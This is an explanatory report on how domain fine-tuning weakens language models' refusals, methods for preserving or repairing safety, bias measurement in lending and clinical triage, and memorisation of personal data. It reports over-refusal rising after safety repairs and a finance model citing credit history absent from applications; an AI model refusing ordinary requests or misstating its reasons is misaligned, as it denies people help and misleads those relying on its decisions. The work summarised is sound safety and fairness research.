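A published safety score applies to the model the provider tested and does not carry over to an adapted version. Even the ranking of two models may change. Across all of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' safety questions, the original Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 5.1%. After both were adapted to mathematics, the rates for their most accurate versions were 8.5% and 6.9%. A firm that rejected Qwen for its original score would have relied on a gap that almost disappeared after adaptation.

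A very poor safety score before adaptation is more informative than a good one. TinyLlama refused none of the harmful requests in Paramkusham's test before adaptation and almost none afterwards, and there is little reason to expect domain data to teach a model to refuse. A good score shows that a model refuses harmful requests, but not how often it will still refuse them after adaptation. Results from another model in the same family are also weak evidence, since the two sizes of MedGemma changed in opposite directions.

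The original model is most useful as a baseline. Developers should run it through the same tests as the adapted version, with the same system prompt, temperature and judge, because published scores may come from different settings. They also have to test the exact version they will release, because a good result from one training run does not guarantee a good result from the next. Repeated runs show how reliable the training method is.

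Safety testing on a provider's service can break the provider's rules. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench questions about promoting political beliefs. They had to leave those questions out of the remaining tests. A bank that plans to send hundreds of harmful requests to a hosted model should arrange this with the provider beforehand.

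Firms that don't change a model's weights also need to retest it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that retrieval can change a model's safety, and Kucherenko and colleagues' experiments showed that a single sentence about the user's profession can multiply the number of refusals. The provider's score was measured without the bank's documents or system prompt, so the bank has to test the complete application even if it hasn't trained the model.

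## Keeping or restoring refusals after adaptation

When tests show that adaptation has weakened a model's refusals, developers can repeat the training in a way that does less damage, or repair the finished model. They can start protecting refusals before training, when they choose the examples.

### Choosing the training examples

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these examples from their gradients. An example's gradient shows which change in the weights would most quickly make its answer more probable. A large gradient usually means the model would have answered very differently.

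They trained separate models on 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 random ones and 3,000 with gradients near the median. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 2.1% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It answered 18.4% after training on the large-gradient examples, 12.7% after the random ones and 5.8% after those near the median. The large-gradient examples tended to require very short answers, such as a category label, where the original model would have written at length. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar answers cause most of the loss of refusals.

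The method works on each batch of training data. It discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes gradients for the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The researchers tested it by training each of three models on general instructions, then mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over these stages, Qwen 2.5's attack success rate was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on a random fifth gave 31.1%, so using less data explains little of the improvement. Capping the size of every gradient gave 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of each step.

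Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.2% to 18.3%, though its results varied widely between stages. Task scores were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning or better. The method needs no safety examples, but it adds 51% to the computation required. It may also remove useful training examples, since a large gradient can mean that the model hasn't yet learned what an example teaches. For instance, a bank training a model to give complaints one-word labels could lose many of the examples that teach it to do so.

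Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, let the adapter set an explicit limit on unwanted change. The adapter supplies a few good examples of the target task and a set of reference prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The ideal weight change Δθ then solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho$$

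with a further limit on the length of Δθ. Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the target task, and ρ is the drift budget. *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on the reference prompts react to a change in the weights.

Suppose *F* is 25 in one direction and 1 in another, and the budget is 0.05. A step of 0.1 uses 0.125 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second, so only the second step fits within the budget. The method picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to the ideal change.

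In the medical test, the researchers trained OLMo 2 7B on 500 of 2,000 exam questions. Selecting the questions at random raised accuracy on a separate medical exam by 3.3 points and lowered truthfulness by 6.9. Selecting them with SAFE-DRIFT raised accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered truthfulness by 3.8. For 77% of the candidate questions, the weight changes that helped with medicine overlapped with those that affected the reference prompts, so protecting the model's behaviour on those prompts meant giving up some of the medical improvement.

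These experiments measured truthfulness, social bias and general skill. Someone adapting a model could use harmful requests as the reference prompts instead, but the results do not show whether this would preserve refusals.

### Protecting refusals during training

Many methods that act during training add a safety term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

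The constant λ is the weight on the safety loss when it is added to the task loss. Suppose an update would lower the task loss from 1.00 to 0.90 but raise the safety loss from 0.10 to 0.30. With λ = 0.2, the total loss would fall from 1.02 to 0.96, so training pushes the model towards the update. With λ = 1, the total would rise from 1.10 to 1.20, so training pushes the model away from it.

The simplest method mixes safety examples into the domain data and uses the ordinary loss on both. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added one safety example for every 100 task examples while fine-tuning three models on seven tasks. The results depended heavily on the source of the safety examples. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 20.2% without safety data. Random examples from the public dataset Aegis lowered it to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails, another public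 dataset, raised it to 59.2%. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails.

They therefore developed a way to select examples by comparing the model's own answer to each harmful request with the refusal in the dataset. An answer's score is the similarity of the model's internal activations to their average over 100 refusals, minus their similarity to the average over 100 harmful answers. The method keeps the examples for which the dataset's refusal outscores the model's own answer by the most. PolicyAlign chooses its training requests on a similar principle.

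Llama 3's average attack success rate was 13.7% with examples selected from BeaverTails and 4.3% with examples selected from Aegis. When the task was answering medical exam questions, the selected Aegis examples reduced attack success from 14.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.4%. Selection helped less with Mistral 7B, which was already weak at refusing harmful requests and still answered 30.0% of them with the better dataset. Over-refusal generally rose as safety improved.

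Zhang and colleagues found that safety can be controlled more easily through the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Raising it tenfold usually improved task accuracy but weakened safety much more. A team adapting a model could try a lower rate first and check whether the task score is still good enough.

Replay repeats examples from the model's earlier safety training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, had the best results with dark experience replay, which also stores the original model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Its loss is

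$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

where *x* is a stored request, *z* is the original model's logits and *f*θ(*x*) is the current model's. Matching all the scores preserves more of the original behaviour than training on the refusal's wording alone.

Gradient projection uses stored safety examples differently. If an update for the new task would increase the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part. Elastic weight consolidation uses the stored examples only to estimate how much each weight matters for safety, and then penalises changes to the important ones:

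$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ^safe is its value before adaptation and *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the model's internal activations on the domain data, so it needs no safety examples.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after training on harmless mathematics or programming data.

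| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics solved | Attack success after programming | Programming solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

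Replay used only 250 safety examples for the 5,000 mathematics problems. In a harder test, where harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, cutting the safety examples to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

However, Alssum and colleagues started from base models and did the safety training themselves, so they had the original data to replay. A bank that downloads a finished assistant usually doesn't have that data. It could collect public harmful requests, record the original model's responses and replay those instead, but this might work less well.

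Replay also made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded alarming. After training on mathematics data that was 10% harmful, the model refused 14.4% of such requests with replay, 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The stored examples paired harmful requests with refusals, so adding harmless requests with proper answers might reduce the problem. With learning without forgetting, the attack success rate jumped to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data.

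Limiting weight changes without including safety examples in the training mix seems less dependable. Bach and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation more than halved the attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 but barely reduced it on Llama 3.1, and that penalising changes in output probabilities did little to reduce it on either model.

### Merging the adapted model with a safer one

An adapter with only a finished model can edit its weights directly. Task arithmetic treats the difference between two models as something one can add to a third:

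$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

The aligned model is a version of the original with extra safety training. Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the original, 0.50 in the aligned model and 0.30 in the adapted one. With α = 0.2, the repaired weight is 0.30 + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.32. The same calculation applies to every weight, including those unrelated to safety.

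Layer-by-layer merging is more selective. SafeMerge measures how closely each layer still matches the weight directions associated with safety. It interpolates a layer towards a safer model only if the layer has moved too far from those directions.

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested both repairs on the SafeTune clinical assistant, whose refusals had weakened after training on patient consultations. It had begun to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. They chose the strength of each repair separately and also tried RESTA, another method based on task arithmetic.

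| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Clinical assistant | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMerge gave the best balance, but it recovered only about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. RESTA lowered both AdvBench refusals and medical accuracy. The repaired assistant clearly refused to help forge a prescription, a request the damaged version had deflected. It also refused to explain how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without a record, whereas the damaged version had repeated a stock sentence about regulations. The assistant improved less on other test requests.

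A safety correction that is too strong can leave a model both less safe and less competent. When the researchers applied task arithmetic at full strength without calibrating it, refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The repair takes seconds, but choosing its strength requires repeated tests of refusals and medical skill, and someone has to train the aligned model first.

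Methods that required more computation sometimes restored more refusals. After legal training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 51.9% of harmful requests on average across seven collections, down from 80.3%. Task arithmetic raised this to 72.8%, unlearning (training a model to make harmful answers less probable) to 82.8%, and repeating the training with a safety constraint to 93.6%. After training on programming data weakened a smaller model's refusals, unlearning raised its refusal rate to 99.1%, above the original 78.1%. These tests contain only harmful requests, so such a high rate could also come from a model that refuses too readily.

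The same method can also perform differently across studies. Lisa, which uses safety data during fine-tuning, kept attack success on Llama 2 to 7.1% or less in Alssum and colleagues' tests, but Seth and colleagues found it barely better than ordinary fine-tuning and ineffective across model families. Anyone adapting a model has to test a method on that model, even if the published results are strong.

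### SPECTRA

SPECTRA also edits finished weights, but it aims to strengthen refusal mainly on harmful requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They first estimate the original model's refusal direction, *r*, by averaging the model's internal activations for 128 harmful requests and subtracting the average for 128 harmless ones.

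The next step finds what the adapted model does with harmful requests. Let *W* be a weight matrix in one of its layers, and let *X* contain the inputs that reach this matrix while the model processes harmful requests. The product *WX* then contains the matrix's outputs. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of these outputs. With the leading directions as the columns of *U*, the low-rank version of the matrix is

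$$\tilde{W} = UU^\top W$$

It keeps the part of each output that lies in those directions and drops the rest. SPECTRA then changes the weights once:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \tilde{W}$$

Take any input *x*, for which the old output was *h* = *Wx*. Substituting it into the new matrix gives

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^\top UU^\top h)\, r$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much refusal signal the output carries within the directions that harmful requests use most. Suppose α is 0.07. The edit would move the output 0.42 along the refusal direction for a harmful request where the number is 6, but only 0.07 for a question about opening hours where it is 1. The strength of the edit therefore varies with the request, without a separate classifier.

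The algebra does not guarantee that harmless requests produce small numbers, but Chhabra and colleagues found that the original model's refusal direction was strongly selective at the last token of the request, just before the answer begins. The adapted model's own direction was only weakly selective there. The ranks chosen for the "low-rank" step were at least half of the full rank, so the step removes less than the term implies. The edit amplifies a signal that is already present, so it should help least with harmful requests that the adapted model no longer represents as harmful.

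The researchers tested five public medical, legal and financial models built from Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2 9B. In the medical version of Llama 2, the attack success rate on harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6%, and scores on two medical knowledge tests did not change. The financial version of Gemma 2 improved most, from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful financial requests, although it lost five points on a general reading test. The financial version of Llama 2 barely changed, from 8.5% to 7.1%.

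False refusals changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. SafeMerge increased them by an average of 15 points in the same comparison. However, ordinary instructions are an easy test because models are most likely to over-refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers tuned the strength and rank for each model, so anyone adapting another model would need to tune them too.

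### Data, cost and access

The table compares the methods with the most useful results. Changes in task score are in percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning or the unrepaired model. The over-refusal figures come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Source | Data and access needed | Extra computing | Change in task score | Change in over-refusal |
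|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out large-gradient examples | Bach and colleagues | Task data, control of training | 51% | −0.1 to +3.9 | – |
| Adding selected safety examples | Zhang and colleagues | Safety dataset, control of training | One model answer per candidate | −1.0 (medicine) | Rises with safety |
| Dark experience replay | Alssum and colleagues | Safety examples, original outputs, control of training | Some extra training | −2.8 (mathematics) | +13.1 |
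| Learning without forgetting | Alssum and colleagues | Original model, control of training | Running both models | −4.4 (mathematics) | +1.7 |
| Task arithmetic | Seth and colleagues | Original and safer models, finished weights | Seconds, plus calibration | −0.6 (medicine) | – |
| SafeMerge | Seth and colleagues | Original and safer models, finished weights | Seconds, plus calibration | +2.5 (medicine) | +15.0 |
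| SPECTRA | Chhabra and colleagues | Original model, sample requests, finished weights | No training, but calibration | 0 (medicine) | +0.2 |

The SafeMerge over-refusal figure comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method.

An organisation that still controls the training should first try a moderate learning rate and a small, checked set of safety examples, including harmless requests that the model should answer. These measures are simple and can be combined with any of the repairs. An organisation that has only downloaded an adapted model can try SafeMerge or SPECTRA if it can also obtain the original model.

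A deployer without the original model may still be able to steer the adapted model's activations as it generates text. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) take the safety direction from an unrelated general model. They don't let that model influence individual tokens, because in one test doing so made a mathematics model keep writing after it had reached correct answers, which cut its accuracy from 79.0% to 27.7%. Steering leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the activations. A deployer that uses a model only through a provider's service can't access the weights or the activations, so it has to rely on the provider or on external filters.

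All these results come from small models, mostly with 2 to 9 billion parameters and none above 13 billion. Several of the models are old. The detailed replay results are for Llama 2, released in 2023, and SPECTRA's tests used only Llama 2 and Gemma 2, although the study was published in 2026. Bach and colleagues included the more recent Qwen3, but only at 4 billion parameters. A larger model might lose fewer refusals during adaptation or respond differently to the same repair.

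### Refusals and domain judgement

Suppose a parent asks a clinic's AI assistant how much fever medicine to give a small child. A safe answer might ask for the child's weight and the strength of the product, check whether the child has taken anything else, and say when to call a doctor. Refusing would leave the parent without help, and confidently giving the wrong dose could injure the child.

Restoring refusals does little to improve the answer to such a question. SPECTRA moves the model towards or away from refusing, but it contains no information about doses. The medical safety test used by Chhabra and colleagues measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the medical knowledge tests count correct exam answers. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still give a dose without asking the child's weight.

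In SafeTune's financial case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, which reduced its general refusals from 91.5% to 87.5%. Weight repair raised them to 93.5%, above the original rate, but the repaired model still refused few requests designed to elicit unfair lending decisions. It refused 4.2% of them, compared with 8.3% for the original model and none for the fine-tuned model before repair. It also still cited protected attributes such as sex or religion in 91.7% of its responses. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 requests, in which 4.2% would be a single refusal. Adding gentle steering returned refusals of these requests to the original 8.3%, which is still very low.

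The original model had never handled unfair lending well, so restoring its behaviour could not solve the problem. Nor could it solve the problem for a hospital whose original model handles dosage questions poorly. The hospital needs examples that pharmacists have written or checked, covering missing information and dangerous combinations as well as requests the model should refuse. PolicyAlign is one way to train a model on professional rules, though its requests focus on violations of those rules. Pharmacists should also judge the repaired model's answers and count refusing an ordinary dosage question as an error.

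## Reducing bias in a specialised application

Seth and colleagues' credit assistant refused few requests designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, but a model can also treat people unfairly when nobody asks it to. One form of bias is unequal decisions or quality of service. A lender's model might reject more applicants from one ethnic group than from another with similar finances, or a clinic's assistant might answer questions about some patients less accurately. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that, in a test of twelve models, accuracy on medical questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

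The other form is demeaning or stereotyped portrayal. The same paper cites work by Zack and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients. A lender can write politely to every applicant and still approve loans unequally, so each form needs its own test. Portrayal can also affect decisions. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatising language in patients' notes skewed the treatments that models chose.

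### Measuring unequal decisions

The simplest measure compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, the selection-rate ratio is

$$\frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

With equal numbers of applicants, group B would get three approvals for every four in group A, a ratio of 0.75. By a common convention, a ratio below 0.8 warrants investigation, but it does not prove discrimination because it does not account for differences in the applicants' finances.

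Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 70 in group A and 50 in group B would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 56 | 40 |
| Approved and would default | 4 | 5 |
| Total approved | 60 | 45 |

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines several measures that lead to different conclusions about these figures. The statistical parity difference is the gap in approval rates between the groups, here 15 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among people who deserve approval. It is zero here because the lender approves 80% of the reliable borrowers in each group (56 of 70 and 40 of 50).

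The lender could raise group B's approvals to 60, but only ten of the people it rejected there would repay. If it approved those ten and five others, it would approve every reliable borrower in group B but only 80% of those in group A. To keep both measures equal, it would have to approve 20 people in group B who would default, compared with four in group A. A lender faces this kind of choice whenever the groups' repayment rates differ. It also has to choose with incomplete records, since it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

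A ratio can also improve while the predicted rates become less accurate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted a model that predicts defaults on agricultural loans, and the ratio between two types of business rose from 0.653 to 1.042. But the predicted default rate for every type of business rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted. The ratio also doesn't cover what happens after a refusal. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) points out that a model with equal outcomes may still require one group to do more to reverse a rejection.

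Another way to test for bias is to submit the same case twice, changing only a detail that indicates the person's group. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, count a model as unbiased if its answer stays the same. This test needs no repayment records, but it cannot show whether the lender's financial criteria are themselves fair.

### When past decisions are the standard

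If an organisation's past decisions were unfair, a model that copies them well will be unfair too. Many organisations face this risk because they have years of past decisions that look like ideal training examples.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared how organisations and models weigh the facts of a case. They fitted a logistic regression to each one's decisions to get a weight for every fact, then took the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. A score of 1 means the same relative weights, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means opposed weights.

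The researchers first used 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models' similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and the more similar models also predicted its rulings more accurately (r = 0.85). When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, similarity rose for eight of the ten models. The gains were statistically significant for three models that had started further from the court, including GPT-5.4-nano, whose similarity rose by 0.91.

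They then tested five of the models on 1,000 German consumer credit cases from the 1990s. The historical ratings relied on protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by anti-discrimination law, such as sex or nationality. Sex and marital status together had a relative weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status had 0.13, not far below length of employment at 0.17.

The models relied more on ordinary financial facts when the prompt included the lender's weights. The average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the models did not adopt the lender's weighting of protected attributes. The weight on sex and marital status stayed at about half the lender's, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and did not change in the fifth.

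A bank that scored these models on agreement with its old decisions would count this resistance as an error, although it protects applicants from discrimination. Matching the court's rulings is a reasonable goal because the rulings apply a published legal standard. The credit ratings, however, mix sound judgements about risk with practices that the law has since restricted, so closer agreement with them could make a model less fair.

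The cause of the resistance is unclear. The providers' safety training may have taught the models not to use protected attributes, or the models may have been unable to adopt the lender's policy for other reasons. The models were also poor at the task, with 44% to 54% accuracy on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%, while a simple regression reached 71.5%.

A bank should not rely on this resistance to protect applicants. Weller and Barkett changed only the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on the same decisions would reward a model for reproducing them. Before fine-tuning, the bank should review the decisions and correct or remove those it would not defend today. It also can't check how a model weighs a factor by asking the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, yet the weight fitted to its decisions fell from 0.15 to 0.03 when the prompt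 included the lender's weights.

### Proxies and instructions to be fair

Deleting protected attributes from the data is not enough, because other facts can act as proxies for them. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, cite an example from Obermeyer and colleagues in which a healthcare algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because past spending on their care had been lower.

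Written rules can have the same effect. A lending policy that tells staff to consider the neighbourhood may treat racial groups differently in a segregated city, even if it never mentions race. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers gave each application to four small models twice, once unchanged and once with the area's figures replaced by those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt left out the applicant's race but included the area's minority population share.

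Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 12.0 percentage points. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would with a full application.

The fourth model, from Mistral, denied the original and altered applications at almost the same rate but gave different reasons for the two. For Hispanic areas in New York, when it denied both versions of an application, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. "Other" gives an applicant little to act on, and an audit of approval rates alone would not have shown this difference.

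Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but raised Qwen 2.5's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. With a general instruction to obey anti-discrimination law, the number of comparisons in which a model gave "Other" significantly more often for the minority area rose from 20 to 35 out of 60. The researchers did not use the models' usual chat format, which may have weakened the instructions. Even so, if the neighbourhood has no legitimate role in a decision, leaving it out of the input is safer than telling a model to ignore it.

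### Fine-tuning on domain data

Domain data may contain few examples from some groups. If a group supplies 2% of a bank's training cases, a model could be wrong about all of them and still be 98% accurate overall. The bank can collect more cases from that group, or add pairs of cases that differ only in a detail about group membership and have the same correct answer. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) took a similar approach, fine-tuning three small models on examples aimed at bias, and all three resisted biased prompts better in each of seven categories.

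Aljohani and colleagues tested how ordinary domain training affects emergency triage for children. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 245 expert-written cases and about 117,000 synthetic case descriptions labelled with nurses' urgency ratings, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then gave the original and tuned models 352 real cases, adding one detail at a time, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter". Across all details, the original model changed its rating 16.0% of the time and the tuned model 5.3%. For race and language alone, the rates were 19.2% and 4.6%. The prompt told both models to disregard such details, so training reduced their influence more than the instruction alone did.

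The tuned model still responded to new information. When the researchers added that a child was turning blue and needed immediate help to breathe, the model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 94.6% for the original. But tuning worsened the model's tendency to lower the urgency when the added detail was a busy night or weekend, from 7.1% of cases to 10.5%.

The test can also miss bias in a model's first rating, because it measures only changes from that rating. Earlier studies found racial and language disparities in nurses' triage ratings. If the training labels contained such disparities, the model could have learned them from how nurses wrote their notes and still given consistent answers when the researchers added a detail.

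General medical training did not guarantee the same benefit. One 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma changed its rating 41.2% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic details to other clinical questions. It found MedGemma the most stable on average, while OpenBioLLM changed more than 60% of its answers in response to several of the added details.

Results in finance are also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance, whose average gap was 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. However, in 7 of 15 comparisons the fine-tuned version cited credit history significantly more often for the minority area, although the applications contained no credit history. The original model did this in none of the comparisons under the same prompt. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) found large disparities on German loan data in FinMA, the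 only finance-tuned model in its comparison, but did not isolate the effect of the tuning.

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval can bring bias into a model's answers without any change to its weights. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) asked questions that the accompanying text did not answer, such as which of two people was the secretary, so the correct answer was "unknown". Their score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that reverse the stereotype, so 30% stereotyped and 20% reversed would score 10.

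On questions about gender, a small Qwen 2.5 model had a bias score of 10.0 without retrieval and 24.0 with ten stereotyped sentences in its input. The average effect was smaller when the text contained the answer. When another model first wrote a neutral summary of the documents, the Qwen model's score fell to 18.3, and bias fell in the three other models tested. Preference training on less biased answers lowered the Qwen model's score only to 21.7. Worked examples in the prompt were unreliable and raised GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 25.2.

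The researchers had chosen those documents for their stereotypes. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used ordinary text from Wikipedia and the web, and bias fell. On their main set of tests, Llama 3 8B's overall bias score dropped from 2.72 to about 2.3 with either source. When they also asked the model to reason step by step, the score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web text. The documents' contents therefore seem to affect bias more than retrieval itself does. A clinic whose notes call patients "difficult" or "drug-seeking" could screen or rewrite those notes before retrieval, as long as it keeps the clinical facts.

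### Debiasing the model itself

Developers can also try to remove a bias from a model's weights or internal activations. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four debiasing methods on ten small models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted bias about race, religion, gender or profession, and the researchers then measured all four. Their score combines fairness with coherence:

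$$\text{score} = C \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

*C* is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible sentence above an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it ranks a stereotype above its opposite. A model with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers *S* to 52 but also lowers *C* to 70, the score drops to 67.2.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, and scores for other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks. A bank that reduces gender bias in its assistant should therefore test again for racial and religious bias before release.

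Cook and Kazinnik had more success with a narrower task. Their models, from mid-2024, offered different loan terms to applicants who differed only in race. Adding a correction to the models' activations reduced the gap between White and Black applicants by a third on average and by up to 70%, without impairing overall performance.

Later fine-tuning can undo such progress. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied models that made equal mortgage decisions for applicants with typically Black and typically White names. The models' activations still carried information about race, and a very small LoRA adapter trained for the purpose made the decisions biased. Fine-tuning on ordinary domain data might not have the same effect.

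The direction of bias can also change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model of the fourteen it tested, favoured applicants with typically White names by 2.12 percentage points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found an advantage for Black and female candidates and a penalty for disabled ones across 29 models. It also found that the providers' alignment training had strengthened these effects. Tests should therefore look for differences in both directions and cover groups that older studies left out.

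A lender may do better without a language model for decisions based on tables of figures. Li and colleagues compared debiasing methods for conventional statistical models with methods that put selected examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt. The conventional methods were 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and 11% more accurate. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data narrowed the difference but gave no significant fairness advantage over the conventional methods. Li and colleagues also found that earlier studies had made language models look fairer by testing them on artificially balanced groups, so a lender should test with the mix of applicants it receives.

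## Protecting personal data in training, retrieval and answers

A lender that tests its model on real applicants, or fine-tunes it on real conversations, handles personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Suppose a bank customer, Ana Duarte, tells the assistant that she missed a loan payment because she was in hospital, and leaves a new phone number. Once the bank adds the conversation to her customer record, her details can leak from six places.

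| Place | How Ana's details get there | How they can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | Developers turn old conversations into training examples | Staff or contractors open the file |
| Weights | The model trains on those examples | The model gives her number to a stranger |
| Retrieval index | The bank indexes its case notes | A search for another customer returns her note |
| Prompt | The application adds her record to the model's input | An outside provider receives it |
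| Answer | The model draws on the record | The reply tells someone more than they should know |
| Logs | The application stores inputs and answers | Copies outlast the original record |

Because the bank can't search the model's weights for Ana's name as it can its files, index and logs, it has to test what the model will output about her.

### Memorisation and how to measure it

A model has memorised a detail when it has learned that particular detail, not just a general pattern. The most direct test is extraction: giving the model some text and checking whether it produces the detail. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) calls a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token input makes the model output that string when the model always chooses the most probable next token. Researchers often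 plant invented details, called canaries, in the training data so that they know exactly which details the model was trained on.

Exposure measures weaker traces of memorisation. The tester ranks the true detail among a set *U* of possible ones by how likely each seems to have been in the training data:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |U| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

With 1,024 possible phone numbers, Ana's would score 10 if it ranked first, 8 if it ranked fourth and 0 if it ranked last.

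Membership inference only tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Revealing that can be harmful in itself, for instance if everyone in the training data had defaulted on a loan. Its usual score, the AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5.

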